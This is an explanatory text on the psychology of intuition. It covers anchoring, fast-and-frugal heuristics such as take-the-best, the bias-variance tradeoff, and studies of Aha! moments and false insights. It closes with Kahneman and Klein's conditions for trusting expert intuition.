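An intuitive estimate can also start from a number that somebody happens to mention. Psychologists call the pull towards that number anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer demonstrated it in Germany in 2000, when they asked car mechanics and dealers to value a ten-year-old Opel. The experts' average valuation was about 2,520 marks when the experimenter first suggested 2,800, and about 3,560 when the experimenter suggested 5,000. The valuations therefore differed by about 1,040 marks, nearly half the 2,200-mark difference between the suggestions, even though the experts had the car in front of them.

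Tversky thought that people start from the number and adjust too little, while Kahneman thought that the number brings related ideas to mind. A high price, for instance, may make a dealer think of the car's good points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Review of Thinking, Fast and Slow by Daniel Kahneman*, later experiments by other psychologists supported both explanations.

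### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer considers explanations such as "people judge by resemblance" too vague because they do not specify which facts a person looks up, in what order, or when the person stops looking. He made this complaint in the title of a 1996 reply to Kahneman and Tversky, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. In his own research, he tries to describe rules of thumb precisely enough to run them on a computer.

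Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, did this for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the answer may know related facts, or cues, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured how well each cue predicts size. Among all pairs of large German cities in which only one had such a team, that city was the bigger one 87 per cent of the time, so the validity of this cue is 0.87. Their rule, take-the-best, works as follows:

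1. **Search rule:** If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess. If you have heard of both, go through the cues one at a time, beginning with the most valid.
2. **Stopping rule:** Stop at the first cue that you know to be true of one city and do not know to be true of the other.
3. **Decision rule:** Choose the city for which the cue is true. If you run out of cues, guess.

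Suppose a student in the mid-1990s believes the following about four cities:

| Cue (validity) | Hamburg | Cologne | Heidelberg | Hamm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| National capital (1.00) | no | no | no | ? |
| Exposition site (0.91) | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Top-league football team (0.87) | yes | yes | no | ? |
| On the Intercity rail line (0.78) | yes | yes | yes | ? |
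| State capital (0.77) | yes | no | no | ? |
| One-letter licence plate (0.75) | no | yes | no | ? |

To compare Cologne with Heidelberg, the student finds that neither is the national capital and moves on to expositions. Cologne has held them and the student isn't sure about Heidelberg, so the student stops there and correctly chooses Cologne. For Hamburg and Cologne, the first four cues don't separate the cities, but Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so the student chooses Hamburg, again correctly. The student never gets to the licence plates, which would have pointed to Cologne. Someone who counted the cues in favour of each city would have had a tie.

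The rule fails for Heidelberg and Hamm. The student has heard only of Heidelberg and so chooses it, but Hamm has more inhabitants. Heidelberg is famous for reasons other than its size.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who knew varying amounts about the cities and compared the rule with five methods that use everything a person knows, including multiple regression, a standard statistical technique for weighting cues. Take-the-best was at least as accurate as all of them and needed less information. But even at its best it was right only about 77 per cent of the time, and it started with the cues in a good order, which a real person would first have to get from somewhere.

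### Knowing a name and knowing a pattern

The first step of take-the-best is to choose the name you know, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the recognition heuristic. It works when people are more likely to have heard of big things than small ones. In a pilot study of 26 students in Chicago, the German cities they had heard of were larger than unfamiliar ones in about 80 per cent of comparisons.

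This has the odd result that knowing less can help. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities but knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, they will have heard of exactly one city, and they will get about 80 per cent of these right. They have to guess the rest, so their overall score is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about any of them has to guess every time and gets only half right. This effect has some experimental support. American and German students each did slightly better with the other country's cities than with their own.

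The recognition heuristic is different from the recognition that Simon saw behind chess intuition. A chess master improves by learning more patterns, whereas the heuristic uses only whether a name is familiar, so it is useless to someone who knows all the names. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, contrasts the general-purpose tools in Gigerenzer's programme, which novices can use, with the thousands of specific patterns that experts build up. An investor who buys shares in a company because its name is familiar is probably using one of these general-purpose tools, even if it feels like an expert's recognition of a good opportunity.

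### Why ignoring information can help

It seems strange that a rule could do well by ignoring relevant facts. The reason is that a method can go wrong in two ways. It may be wrong on average, which statisticians call bias. (This is a technical term and does not imply faulty thinking.) Or its answers may depend too much on which examples it happened to learn from, which they call variance. When the error is squared, the average error of a prediction splits neatly into parts:

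expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is whatever nobody could have predicted from the available facts. Methods that use more information tend to have less bias, but they have to estimate more from the same examples, which increases their variance.

Julie's case can show how this works. Imagine predicting the grades of many students from how well they read at four, when the true correlation is 0.3. The forecaster knows the average and spread of both reading and grades, and has to decide how far to move from the average GPA for each standard deviation of reading. The best multiplier is 0.3, but the forecaster may not know this. If reading and grades both follow bell curves, the errors in standardised units are:

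| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the grade to the reading (multiplier 1) | 0.49 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| Ignore reading (multiplier 0) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Estimate the multiplier from 10 students | 0 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Estimate it from 10 students, then halve it | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Estimate it from 30 students | 0 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
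| Know the true multiplier (0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A forecaster with records of only ten students predicts better by ignoring reading than by estimating its effect, but with thirty students, estimating works better. Matching is much worse than either, even though it is as simple as ignoring reading. A simple rule predicts well only if its bias is small, and the bias of matching is large whenever the evidence is weak.

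Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics*, explains that fast and frugal rules succeed because they avoid overfitting, or mistaking accidents in a few examples for lasting patterns. Gigerenzer (2008) therefore rejects the idea that people use rules of thumb only because their minds are limited. The table partly supports him. Even a perfect calculator would do better to ignore reading than to fully trust an estimate from ten students, though it would do better still to trust the estimate halfway.

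Investors face a similar choice. The economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. To use his method, an investor has to estimate each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how the returns of each pair of assets move together. For 25 assets, that makes 350 estimates. The alternative is to put the same amount into each asset, which requires no estimates.

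In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven datasets. None of the 14 consistently earned better returns for the risk taken. They calculated that, with returns like those of the US stock market, Markowitz's basic method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and about 500 years for 50 assets.

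Later studies found more support for optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the earlier comparison had estimated expected returns from too few years of data. When they used longer records, or even rough but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios did better than equal ones. In *It's All in the Timing* (2012), Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued that the 2009 study had given the optimised portfolios overambitious targets, which led to extreme trading. They found fairly simple methods that beat equal division even after trading costs. In *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined optimisation with equal division, much like halving the multiplier in the table, and did better than with either alone.

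Equal division is therefore a good rule for an investor with little data, but other methods can beat it. The 2009 study also mostly used assets that were already well diversified, such as whole industries or national stock markets, so someone who divides their savings equally among three friends' start-ups can't expect the rule to work as well.

### What the two programmes disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an error. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In one version, 89 per cent of people ranked her as more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer and his colleague Peter Todd reply that people need rules that get things right in the world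 more than they need judgements that are logically consistent with each other. This is a reasonable defence of people who get Linda wrong, since she is fictional and their mistake harms no one. It doesn't defend people who are wrong about Julie or the used car, because their mistakes are about grades and prices.

The two sides also choose different tasks. Kahneman says he and Tversky studied errors because errors reveal how the mind works, while a correct answer can come about in many ways. That is a good reason, but problems chosen to reveal errors can't show how often people go wrong in daily life. Gigerenzer and Goldstein object that problems like Linda's supply all the facts, whereas people usually have to rely on memory. Their own test has a similar limitation, because questions about German cities come with several good cues, unlike most questions in life.

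The wording of a question also affects people's intuitive answers. When asked for percentages, people estimated on average that 18 per cent of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, but that 30 per cent were over 55 and had had one. This is impossible, because the second group is part of the first. When Kahneman and Tversky asked instead how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only a minority made this mistake. Kahneman suspects that people then imagine the men standing in a room and see that one group is inside the other.

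The two sides disagree less about how often rules of thumb fail than their reputations suggest. In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "in general, these heuristics are quite useful", though they sometimes lead to severe errors. In 2011, Kahneman said that most of what people do is fine and that he and Tversky had never meant to suggest otherwise. He said they had focused on flaws because there was more to say about them. Neither side has sampled ordinary judgements in a way that would give an overall error rate.

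Professional forecasters thought that a California earthquake causing a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in the United States, which is the same mistake people make in the Linda problem. Experience did help people who traded sports cards. Inexperienced traders bid an average of $4.05 for a set of cards in good condition but only $1.82 for the same set with some worn cards added, apparently because they judged the typical card instead of the total. Very experienced traders made the same mistake to a much smaller degree. Each of these traders saw only one set, and the mistake disappeared when people saw both sets together.

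Kahneman and Gigerenzer also disagree about how intuition works. Kahneman doubts that the brain needs frugal rules, since it can process a lot of information at once. This is a good objection to the idea that people ignore facts to save effort, but not to the idea that ignoring facts can prevent overfitting. In his 2023 book *The Intelligence of Intuition*, Gigerenzer still puts rules of thumb at the centre of good intuition, and argues that the same rule can guide both a person's intuition and their deliberate reasoning. Both sides accept that people often judge by simple procedures they aren't aware of, and that these procedures work in some settings and fail in others.

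### Where a rule of thumb comes from

A person can use a rule of thumb in a situation they have never met, but the rule itself may come from experience. Klein notes that, in Gigerenzer's programme, people can acquire such rules through their own learning, from other people or through evolution. In a study by Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami, experienced burglars and police officers both used take-the-best to judge which houses a burglar would choose, while novices tended to weigh up all the cues. The burglars looked first for an alarm, and the police officers looked first for doors and windows that were easy to reach from the ground. Each group had presumably learned its order of cues from experience.

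People can also follow a rule for years before anyone puts it into words. Baseball players who run to catch a high ball watch it and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. Most don't know they are doing this. Once researchers had worked out the rule, coaches could teach it to beginners.

Sometimes a profession draws a rule from collected experience and teaches its members only the rule. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe such a rule for deciding which heart-attack patients are at high risk. The doctor first checks whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual readings) in the first 24 hours was above 91. If it wasn't, the patient is at high risk. If it was, the doctor checks the patient's age, and anyone aged 62.5 or under is at low risk. An older patient is at high risk only if they also have sinus tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat.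 The doctor asks at most three questions and ignores how far the patient's blood pressure and age are from the limits.

The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues derived this rule from the records of earlier patients. A new doctor can use it to benefit from many cases without having seen any of them, and with enough practice may come to sense which patients are in danger without going through the questions. This intuition is compiled as long as the patients resemble those in the records. It becomes more of a leap in a hospital whose patients are much younger, or after a new treatment has changed who survives, and the doctor would not learn of the difference from the three questions.

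## Intuition as sudden insight

The take-the-best heuristic chooses between options that are already given, such as Hamburg and Cologne. An insight supplies a new candidate answer, suddenly and whole. For example, someone looking for one word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" may stare at them for ten seconds before "apple" comes to mind.

Psychologists use the word "insight" for a type of puzzle, for the change in thinking that solves it, and for the "Aha!" feeling that comes with the solution. These don't always occur together. People sometimes solve an insight puzzle by working through the possibilities one by one, and sometimes have an "Aha!" feeling about a wrong answer. *Brain Activations and Functional Connectivity Patterns* lists several features that appear in definitions of insight, including that the person has no access to the steps that led to the solution and that the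 solution is correct. Correctness is better left out of the definition, because otherwise we can't ask how often insights are right.

### Poincaré's omnibus

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of an insight in a 1908 lecture about work he had done almost thirty years earlier. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. The sine function repeats when a fixed amount is added to its input. Poincaré's functions, which he later named Fuchsian functions, repeat under a much richer set of changes. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. He recalled ideas colliding until two locked together, and by morning he had shown that one class of these functions did exist. Writing out the results took him a few hours.

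Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which many parallels to a line can pass through one point. He had no time to check this because he went on with a conversation, but he "felt absolute certainty at once". He verified the result at home.

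The story has four phases: long work, a pause, a sudden idea and a later check. It is good evidence that an idea can seem to come from nowhere to someone who has prepared for it, and that certainty can come before any proof. It is weaker evidence that Poincaré's mind was working on the problem during the excursion. The break may have let him forget some unhelpful approaches, or he may have thought about the problem for a moment and not remembered doing so decades later. Such stories also change in the retelling. Dörfler and Ackermann say that Poincaré defined the first Fuchsian functions on the omnibus step, although by his own account he had already found them during the sleepless night. They also quote Mozart as saying that he didn't know where his musical ideas came from, but historians regard the letter containing that quotation as a forgery.

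An even bigger limitation is that people seldom report insights that came to nothing. But Poincaré admitted that the feeling of certainty had sometimes deceived him, especially about ideas that came when he was half asleep in bed, and that he found out only when he tried to prove them.

### The argument for two forms of intuition

Dörfler and Ackermann rely on such stories in arguing that intuitive insight is different from intuitive judgement. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

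1. Any knowledge that has the usual features of intuition, such as arriving quickly and without an explanation, is intuitive.
2. Nearly all accounts of such knowledge come from two areas, decisions and creative work.
3. Someone making a decision intuitively is judging something, such as an option or a direction. Management researchers have mostly assumed that all intuition works this way.
4. Scientists and artists report ideas that did not exist before they had them. These ideas have the same features, but they are not judgements.
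5. The underlying process is similar in both cases. Someone exploring a dark room with a stick soon stops noticing the pressure on their palm and notices the room instead. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of combining "integration". In a judgement, a person integrates aspects of a situation into a sense of what to do. In an insight, a person integrates pieces of knowledge into something new.

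On this view, someone who sees that an act is evil makes an intuitive moral judgement, while the first person to think that everyone is born equal had a moral insight. Even on this view, judgement and insight rarely occur in a pure form, because a decision-maker may have to invent the options and a scientist has to judge which ideas to pursue.

The fourth premise depends on people's memories of their own discoveries, but the distinction is useful even if some of those memories are wrong. The hunch behind AWS included the idea of renting out computing power and a judgement that enough customers would pay for it. Someone could have had the idea and been wrong about the customers.

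The argument is weaker where they define the limits of intuitive insight. They exclude insights into well-structured problems, such as riddles, because the solver can explain the answer and others can check it. They say that intuitive insight solves ill-structured problems and that its solutions are always partly subjective. But Poincaré is one of their main examples, and his idea about the transformations was either true or false. If they were right about the boundary, we could learn nothing about creative discovery from most experiments on insight. Puzzles and discoveries seem more likely to differ by degree, in how much the person has to know and how long it takes to find out whether the idea works.

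They also report that interviews with Nobel laureates and people of similar standing inclined them to believe that every significant creative result has come from intuition. Even if that is true, interviews with successful people can't show how many intuitions failed.

### How psychologists study insight

The three words that lead to "apple" are a remote associates problem. Each has one right answer, and psychologists can give a person a hundred of them in a session. After each answer, they ask whether it came suddenly or the person worked it out by trying one word after another. People solve these problems both ways, so psychologists can use the same kind of puzzle to compare insight with analysis.

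In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe gave people puzzles and asked them to rate at regular intervals how "warm" they felt, meaning how close to the answer. According to *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022), warmth rose gradually before a correct answer on ordinary mathematics and logic problems, but on insight problems it jumped just before the solution. People apparently couldn't feel an insight coming. In a study published a year earlier, Metcalfe had also found that people who felt close to an answer often went on to give a plausible wrong one.

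Kenneth Bowers and his colleagues used remote associates differently in 1990. They showed people two sets of three words, one with a common associate and one random. When people couldn't find the associate, they had to guess which set had one, and they guessed better than chance. This suggests that people can have some information about a solution before they find it. The finding is compatible with the warmth ratings, because someone may pick the right set without feeling any closer to an answer. An insight may therefore begin to form gradually even if it arrives suddenly.

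### How often insights are right

Carola Salvi, a psychologist then at Northwestern University, suspected that people might trust insights only because they remember the good ones. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, tested this with four types of puzzle. In the experiment with remote associates, 38 people each saw 120 problems. The other experiments used anagrams, rebus puzzles (such as DECI SION, for "split decision") and scrambled pictures of objects. These were the percentages of answers that were correct:

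| Puzzle | Insight | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Remote associates | 94 | 78 |
| Anagrams | 98 | 92 |
| Rebus puzzles | 79 | 63 |
| Scrambled pictures | 78 | 42 |

The percentages leave out puzzles that people did not answer, which matters because people had only 15 or 16 seconds. Someone trying words one at a time will have a candidate to offer when time is nearly up, while someone waiting for an insight will not. The university's account, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* by Otto, reports that 34 per cent of the answers to word puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the earlier ones, and that most of the late mistakes came from analysis.

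Salvi and colleagues themselves offer this as an explanation. They think insights come to mind only when the unconscious work is complete, while people can break off an analysis early and guess. A few guesses would be enough to produce the whole difference. Suppose that finished analyses were right 94 per cent of the time, just like insights, and that last-second guesses were right 20 per cent of the time. If 22 per cent of the analytic answers were guesses, the overall figure for analysis would be:

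0.78 × 0.94 + 0.22 × 0.20 ≈ 0.78

Nobody knows the real proportion of guesses, but the experiment can't show that insight is more accurate than analysis people have time to finish.

Strickland and colleagues gave people more time, four minutes for each problem, and let them leave problems blank. Each problem was a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, such as VI = VI + V, which people had to correct by moving one stick. (Turning the first V into an X gives XI = VI + V.) Of the answers that came with an Aha!, 76 per cent were right, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The difference was about as large as in Salvi's word puzzles, but only 46 people took part in this condition and the result was not statistically significant.

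A second group got a hint that a V can become an X. In this group, 91 per cent of the answers with an Aha! were right, compared with 70 per cent of those without one. But on the problems the hint applied to, answers with an Aha! were no more likely to be right, because many people now solved these problems without one. An Aha! may therefore be most informative when people have no reliable method.

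Strickland and colleagues also collected eleven earlier comparisons, including three of Salvi's. Insight answers were right more often than analytic ones in all eleven, but their accuracy ranged from 57 per cent for working out magic tricks to 98 per cent for anagrams. Even with remote associates, 94 per cent is not typical. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports an experiment with 435 people in which 63 per cent of insight answers and 38 per cent of analytic answers were right. The accuracy of an insight depends a lot on the puzzles and on who is solving them.

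Two other things may exaggerate the advantage. First, insights may happen more on easy problems. *Mind wandering “Ahas” versus mindful reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.85 between how strongly people rated a remote associates problem as solved by insight and how often they solved it. Second, Strickland and colleagues, like some earlier researchers, told people that an Aha! includes being relatively confident that the answer is right. Someone who doubted their answer would then be less likely to report an Aha!, so insight may seem more accurate partly because confident answers are more often right. It is also easy to be rightly confident about "apple", since it takes a second to see that it goes with all three words.

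An Aha! moment is decent evidence that an answer to a puzzle is correct, but it is much less clear how far this extends beyond puzzles. Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?* points out that real problems can take months or years to solve, and that some have no perfect solution.

### When the feeling misleads

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) suggested that people treat the Aha! feeling as a sign that unconscious processes have found a promising solution, and rely on it instead of slowly reviewing the evidence. They called this the eureka heuristic. It resembles attribute substitution, in that people answer "Did this come to me as an insight?" instead of "Is this true?" The heuristic should fail when something other than the idea causes the feeling.

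Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested this by showing 300 people statements, some of which had a scrambled word, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had solved its anagram, even when the statement was false. The effect was strongest when the anagram gave them an Aha!, with a difference of 0.629 standard deviations. Unscrambling "lithium" makes the statement readable but is not evidence that it is true.

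A larger experiment used claims that nobody can easily check. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, asked people to solve a scrambled word in claims such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" and then rate the claims from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). Claims that came with an Aha! scored 7.21 on average and the others 6.35. The experiment had 1,500 recruits, and a repeat with another 1,500 gave averages of 7.34 and 6.52. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also appeared among solved anagrams alone, so it wasn't simply the result of getting the word right.

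In a follow-up, some people solved the anagram on its own and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. Their ratings averaged 5.98, almost the same as the 5.97 from people who rated each claim before doing an anagram. Ratings from people who solved the anagram inside the claim averaged 6.94. The pause may have let the feeling fade, but it also separated the feeling from the claim, so waiting ten seconds may not help somebody whose Aha! is about the idea itself.

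In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) induced false insights in students. They gave 150 students lists of related words to remember, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", followed by anagrams. One of the anagrams was a scramble of ENDANGER that looked like GARDENER. The students had no time limit, but they gave a wrong answer and reported an Aha! moment on 37 per cent of these trick anagrams, compared with between 7 and 9 per cent of the others. On average, they rated the strength of their false insights at 5.8 out of 10 and their correct ones at 6.1, a difference so small that the strength of a single insight is little help in judging whether it is correct.

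Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) ran the task with 255 people in *The illusion of insight*. A simple warning made no difference, but explaining exactly how the trick worked reduced false insights slightly.

These experiments show that a false insight can come from the same source as a good one: memories that recent experience has made easy to retrieve. A physician who has seen several cases of one disease in a week might have a false insight about the next patient for a similar reason, although none of these experiments tested physicians. The experiments can't show how common false insights are, because the researchers designed them to mislead people in ways that ordinary problems may not.

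### Writers and physicists

McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, looked at professionals' own ideas. They reanalysed diaries that Shelly Gable, one of the team, had collected with other colleagues for a study published in 2019. Every evening for 14 days, 53 professional writers and 45 physicists described their most creative idea of the day, if they had one. They said whether it had felt like an Aha! moment and rated how creative it was on a seven-point scale. Six months later, they saw their ideas again and gave each one a new rating. These were the average ratings:

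| Ideas | Same evening | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an Aha! | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an Aha! | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers' Aha! ideas were the only ones whose ratings fell. Their lead over the writers' other ideas shrank from 1.12 points to 0.26. Among the physicists, Aha! ideas were 0.82 points ahead at first and still 0.65 ahead six months later. McGuinness and colleagues call the early overrating an "Aha! glow". They argue that physicists usually work on problems with one right answer, so their insights can be a good sign that they have found it. Writers choose among many possible ideas and have nothing definite to compare them with.

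The pattern has other possible explanations. The writers' Aha! ideas had by far the highest ratings at first, and high ratings tend to fall the second time for the same reason that Julie's grades are probably less impressive than her early reading. For instance, a writer who was in a good mood one evening might have found the day's idea both more creative and more like an Aha!. The writers were also about fifteen years older than the physicists on average, and physicists sometimes do open-ended work too.

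Also, the physicists and writers rated their own ideas. Nobody checked whether the physicists' ideas were correct or whether readers liked what the writers wrote. A physicist who still admires an idea after six months may have tested it, or may just have grown attached to it.

The second study avoided some of these problems by giving the same 100 people two tasks. They attempted 30 remote associates problems and thought of five creative uses each for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After every answer, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. They also rated their confidence in each remote associates answer and the creativity of each use. Two judges, who didn't see these ratings, scored the uses for creativity.

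On the word problems, each extra point of insight nearly doubled the odds that the answer was right. On the creative task, each extra point went with a rise of 0.27 in people's ratings of their own ideas but only 0.08 in the judges' scores, both on roughly five-point scales. McGuinness and colleagues had expected insight to have no relation to the judges' scores, so it predicted them slightly better than expected.

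The average correlation between the strength of an insight and the quality of the answer was 0.59 for the word problems and 0.16 for the creative uses. Judging creativity is less exact than marking answers right or wrong, but the judges agreed well enough that this probably explains little of the gap. The instructions may explain more. People who couldn't solve a word problem had to write their best guess, and such guesses are usually wrong and seldom feel like insights. The creative task had no equivalent of a failed guess.

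McGuinness and colleagues suggest that the glow may still be useful, because it encourages people to develop ideas whose value nobody can judge yet. In the diaries, people felt more inspired on days when they had an Aha!, averaging 3.34 out of 5 compared with 2.95 on other days. But inspiration may also make insights more likely, and the diaries don't show which causes which.

### Is insight also a kind of recognition?

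Kahneman and Klein, following Simon, think that sudden insight is also recognition of patterns in memory. Dörfler and Ackermann report that Kahneman told them he was sure Simon's view allowed for combining things into new wholes. Simon's theory explains why Poincaré needed to know both his functions and non-Euclidean geometry before he could see that they used the same transformations. It also fits the GARDENER experiment, in which people found the wrong pattern in memory.

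The theory that intuition is recognition does not explain how people find a pattern that nobody has stored. A chess master recognises an arrangement of pawns because similar arrangements have come up before, but Poincaré had never seen anyone connect the two parts of mathematics that he connected. Almost any two subjects are alike in some way, and the theory doesn't explain why the useful resemblance came to mind, or why it came to him on the step of an omnibus instead of at his desk.

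Familiar patterns can also get in the way. People who know Roman numerals see V as one unit, and they have to see it as two sticks to turn it into an X. Strickland and colleagues describe a theory in which insight depends on breaking up such chunks or on dropping an assumption, such as the belief that only the numbers in an equation can change. In these cases, the solver has to stop seeing what experience has taught them to see. Recognition might supply the answer afterwards, but it can't have removed the obstacle.

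The theory also leaves open how reliable a new connection between two patterns is. A master's patterns are trustworthy because the master has learned from many games which ones lead to good moves. A new connection hasn't been tested in this way, even if the person knows both patterns well. Poincaré had good reason to trust his knowledge of the functions and of the geometry, but he had never had the chance to find out whether they belonged together.

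## How to tell which kind of intuition an expert is having

According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition feels the same as one that comes from a poor rule of thumb. Poincaré felt certain about an untested idea as he stepped onto the omnibus, and a grandmaster can feel just as certain about a move based on years of corrected mistakes.

An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of which kind of intuition they are having. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training by interviewing them and watching them in field tests. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and eventually in combat. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure, an experience he called the illusion of validity.

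Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. An assessor may feel certain that a candidate who speaks loudly, stands up straight and takes charge of an exercise will make a good officer, even though these may all be signs of the same self-assurance, which may have little to do with leading soldiers. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to make people too confident.

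Knowing more about a subject doesn't solve the problem. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which information technology professionals and students answered questions such as what percentage of Americans used online banking in January 2001. Each person gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the answer. The professionals' estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were narrower, and in both groups fewer than half of the ranges contained the answer.

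Weather forecasters do much better. When they said there was a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. They make a forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether it was right, so they can learn how confident to be as well as what to predict. Some experts' confidence is therefore informative, but we have to look at an expert's track record to know whether theirs is.

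### Kahneman and Klein's argument

Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by its setting and not by how it feels. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A skilled intuition is an act of recognition, as Simon held.
2. Recognition can be reliable only if the setting contains valid cues, which are signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The expert need not be able to name them.
3. The expert must also have had a chance to learn these cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.
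4. When either condition is missing, an intuition may still come to mind, often from a rule of thumb.
5. People can't tell from the inside where an intuition came from, and their confidence is an unreliable guide.
6. Anyone deciding whether to trust an intuition should therefore ask how valid the setting is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

Settings vary a lot in validity. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. But if public information showed that a share was about to rise, people would buy it at once and its price would already be higher. So experience can teach a fire commander to predict a collapse, but it mostly can't teach a trader to predict share prices. A valid setting can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands but come out ahead over time because they make better bets.

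The argument gives a good reason to trust intuitions that meet both conditions, but a weaker reason to reject the rest. Kahneman and Klein write that without a chance to learn, a valid intuition can only come from "a lucky accident" or magic. But a rule of thumb can suit a setting that the person has never studied, as the recognition heuristic did for German cities. So an intuition may still be true when the conditions are missing, even though the expert's history doesn't support it.

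The third premise also needs to cover what people learn from others. Larrick and Feiler point out that people don't have to find out for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous, and that medical students learn the results of thousands of past studies before they practise on patients. But what a profession teaches can be wrong, as it was when doctors spent centuries treating illness by bleeding people.

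### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting kind if its feedback is quick and clear, and wicked if its feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He would feel a patient's tongue to confirm his intuition, and the patient would then fall ill. The physician was spreading the disease himself, because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

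This is worse than an unpredictable setting such as trading, where someone who keeps careful records may eventually notice that they are right only half the time. The physician saw many patients, soon found out what happened to them and had an excellent record. But a record can't reveal this type of mistake, because the judgement helps to bring about the outcome. He could have discovered it by writing down his predictions and then not touching some of the patients he expected to fall ill. Weather forecasters don't need such a test because their predictions don't affect the weather.

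Hiring managers face a milder version of the problem. They see how their recruits turn out, but seldom learn what became of the people they rejected. If 80 per cent of a manager's recruits do well, the manager may take this as proof of good judgement, even though 80 per cent of the rejected candidates might have done well too.

Shopkeepers also get incomplete feedback. Suppose demand for umbrellas over four weeks is 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the shop stocks 60 each week. It sells 30, 50, 60 and 60. Average sales are 50, but average demand is 60, and the shopkeeper doesn't see the unmet demand. Larrick, Feiler and Jordan Tong found in experiments that such feedback leads people to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in managing supplies and have an incentive to be accurate.

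Hogarth and his colleagues later generalized the idea, in work that the engineer Marc Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. They distinguish the setting where people learn something from the setting where they use it, and call the learning setting kind if the two match and wicked if they don't. The manager's setting is wicked because the manager learns from people who passed the interview but has to judge everyone who applies.

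### Professions and tasks

The psychologist James Shanteau noticed that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different ones. According to Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, researchers on decision-making had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive psychologists had looked at experts in subjects that stay the same, such as physics. Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations and sorted them by how well experienced people performed:

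| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

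Experts in the first group tend to judge things rather than people, face similar problems repeatedly, and find out whether they were right. These features usually occur together, so we can't tell from the lists which matters most. It is also easier to show that a grain inspector has made a mistake than that a court judge has.

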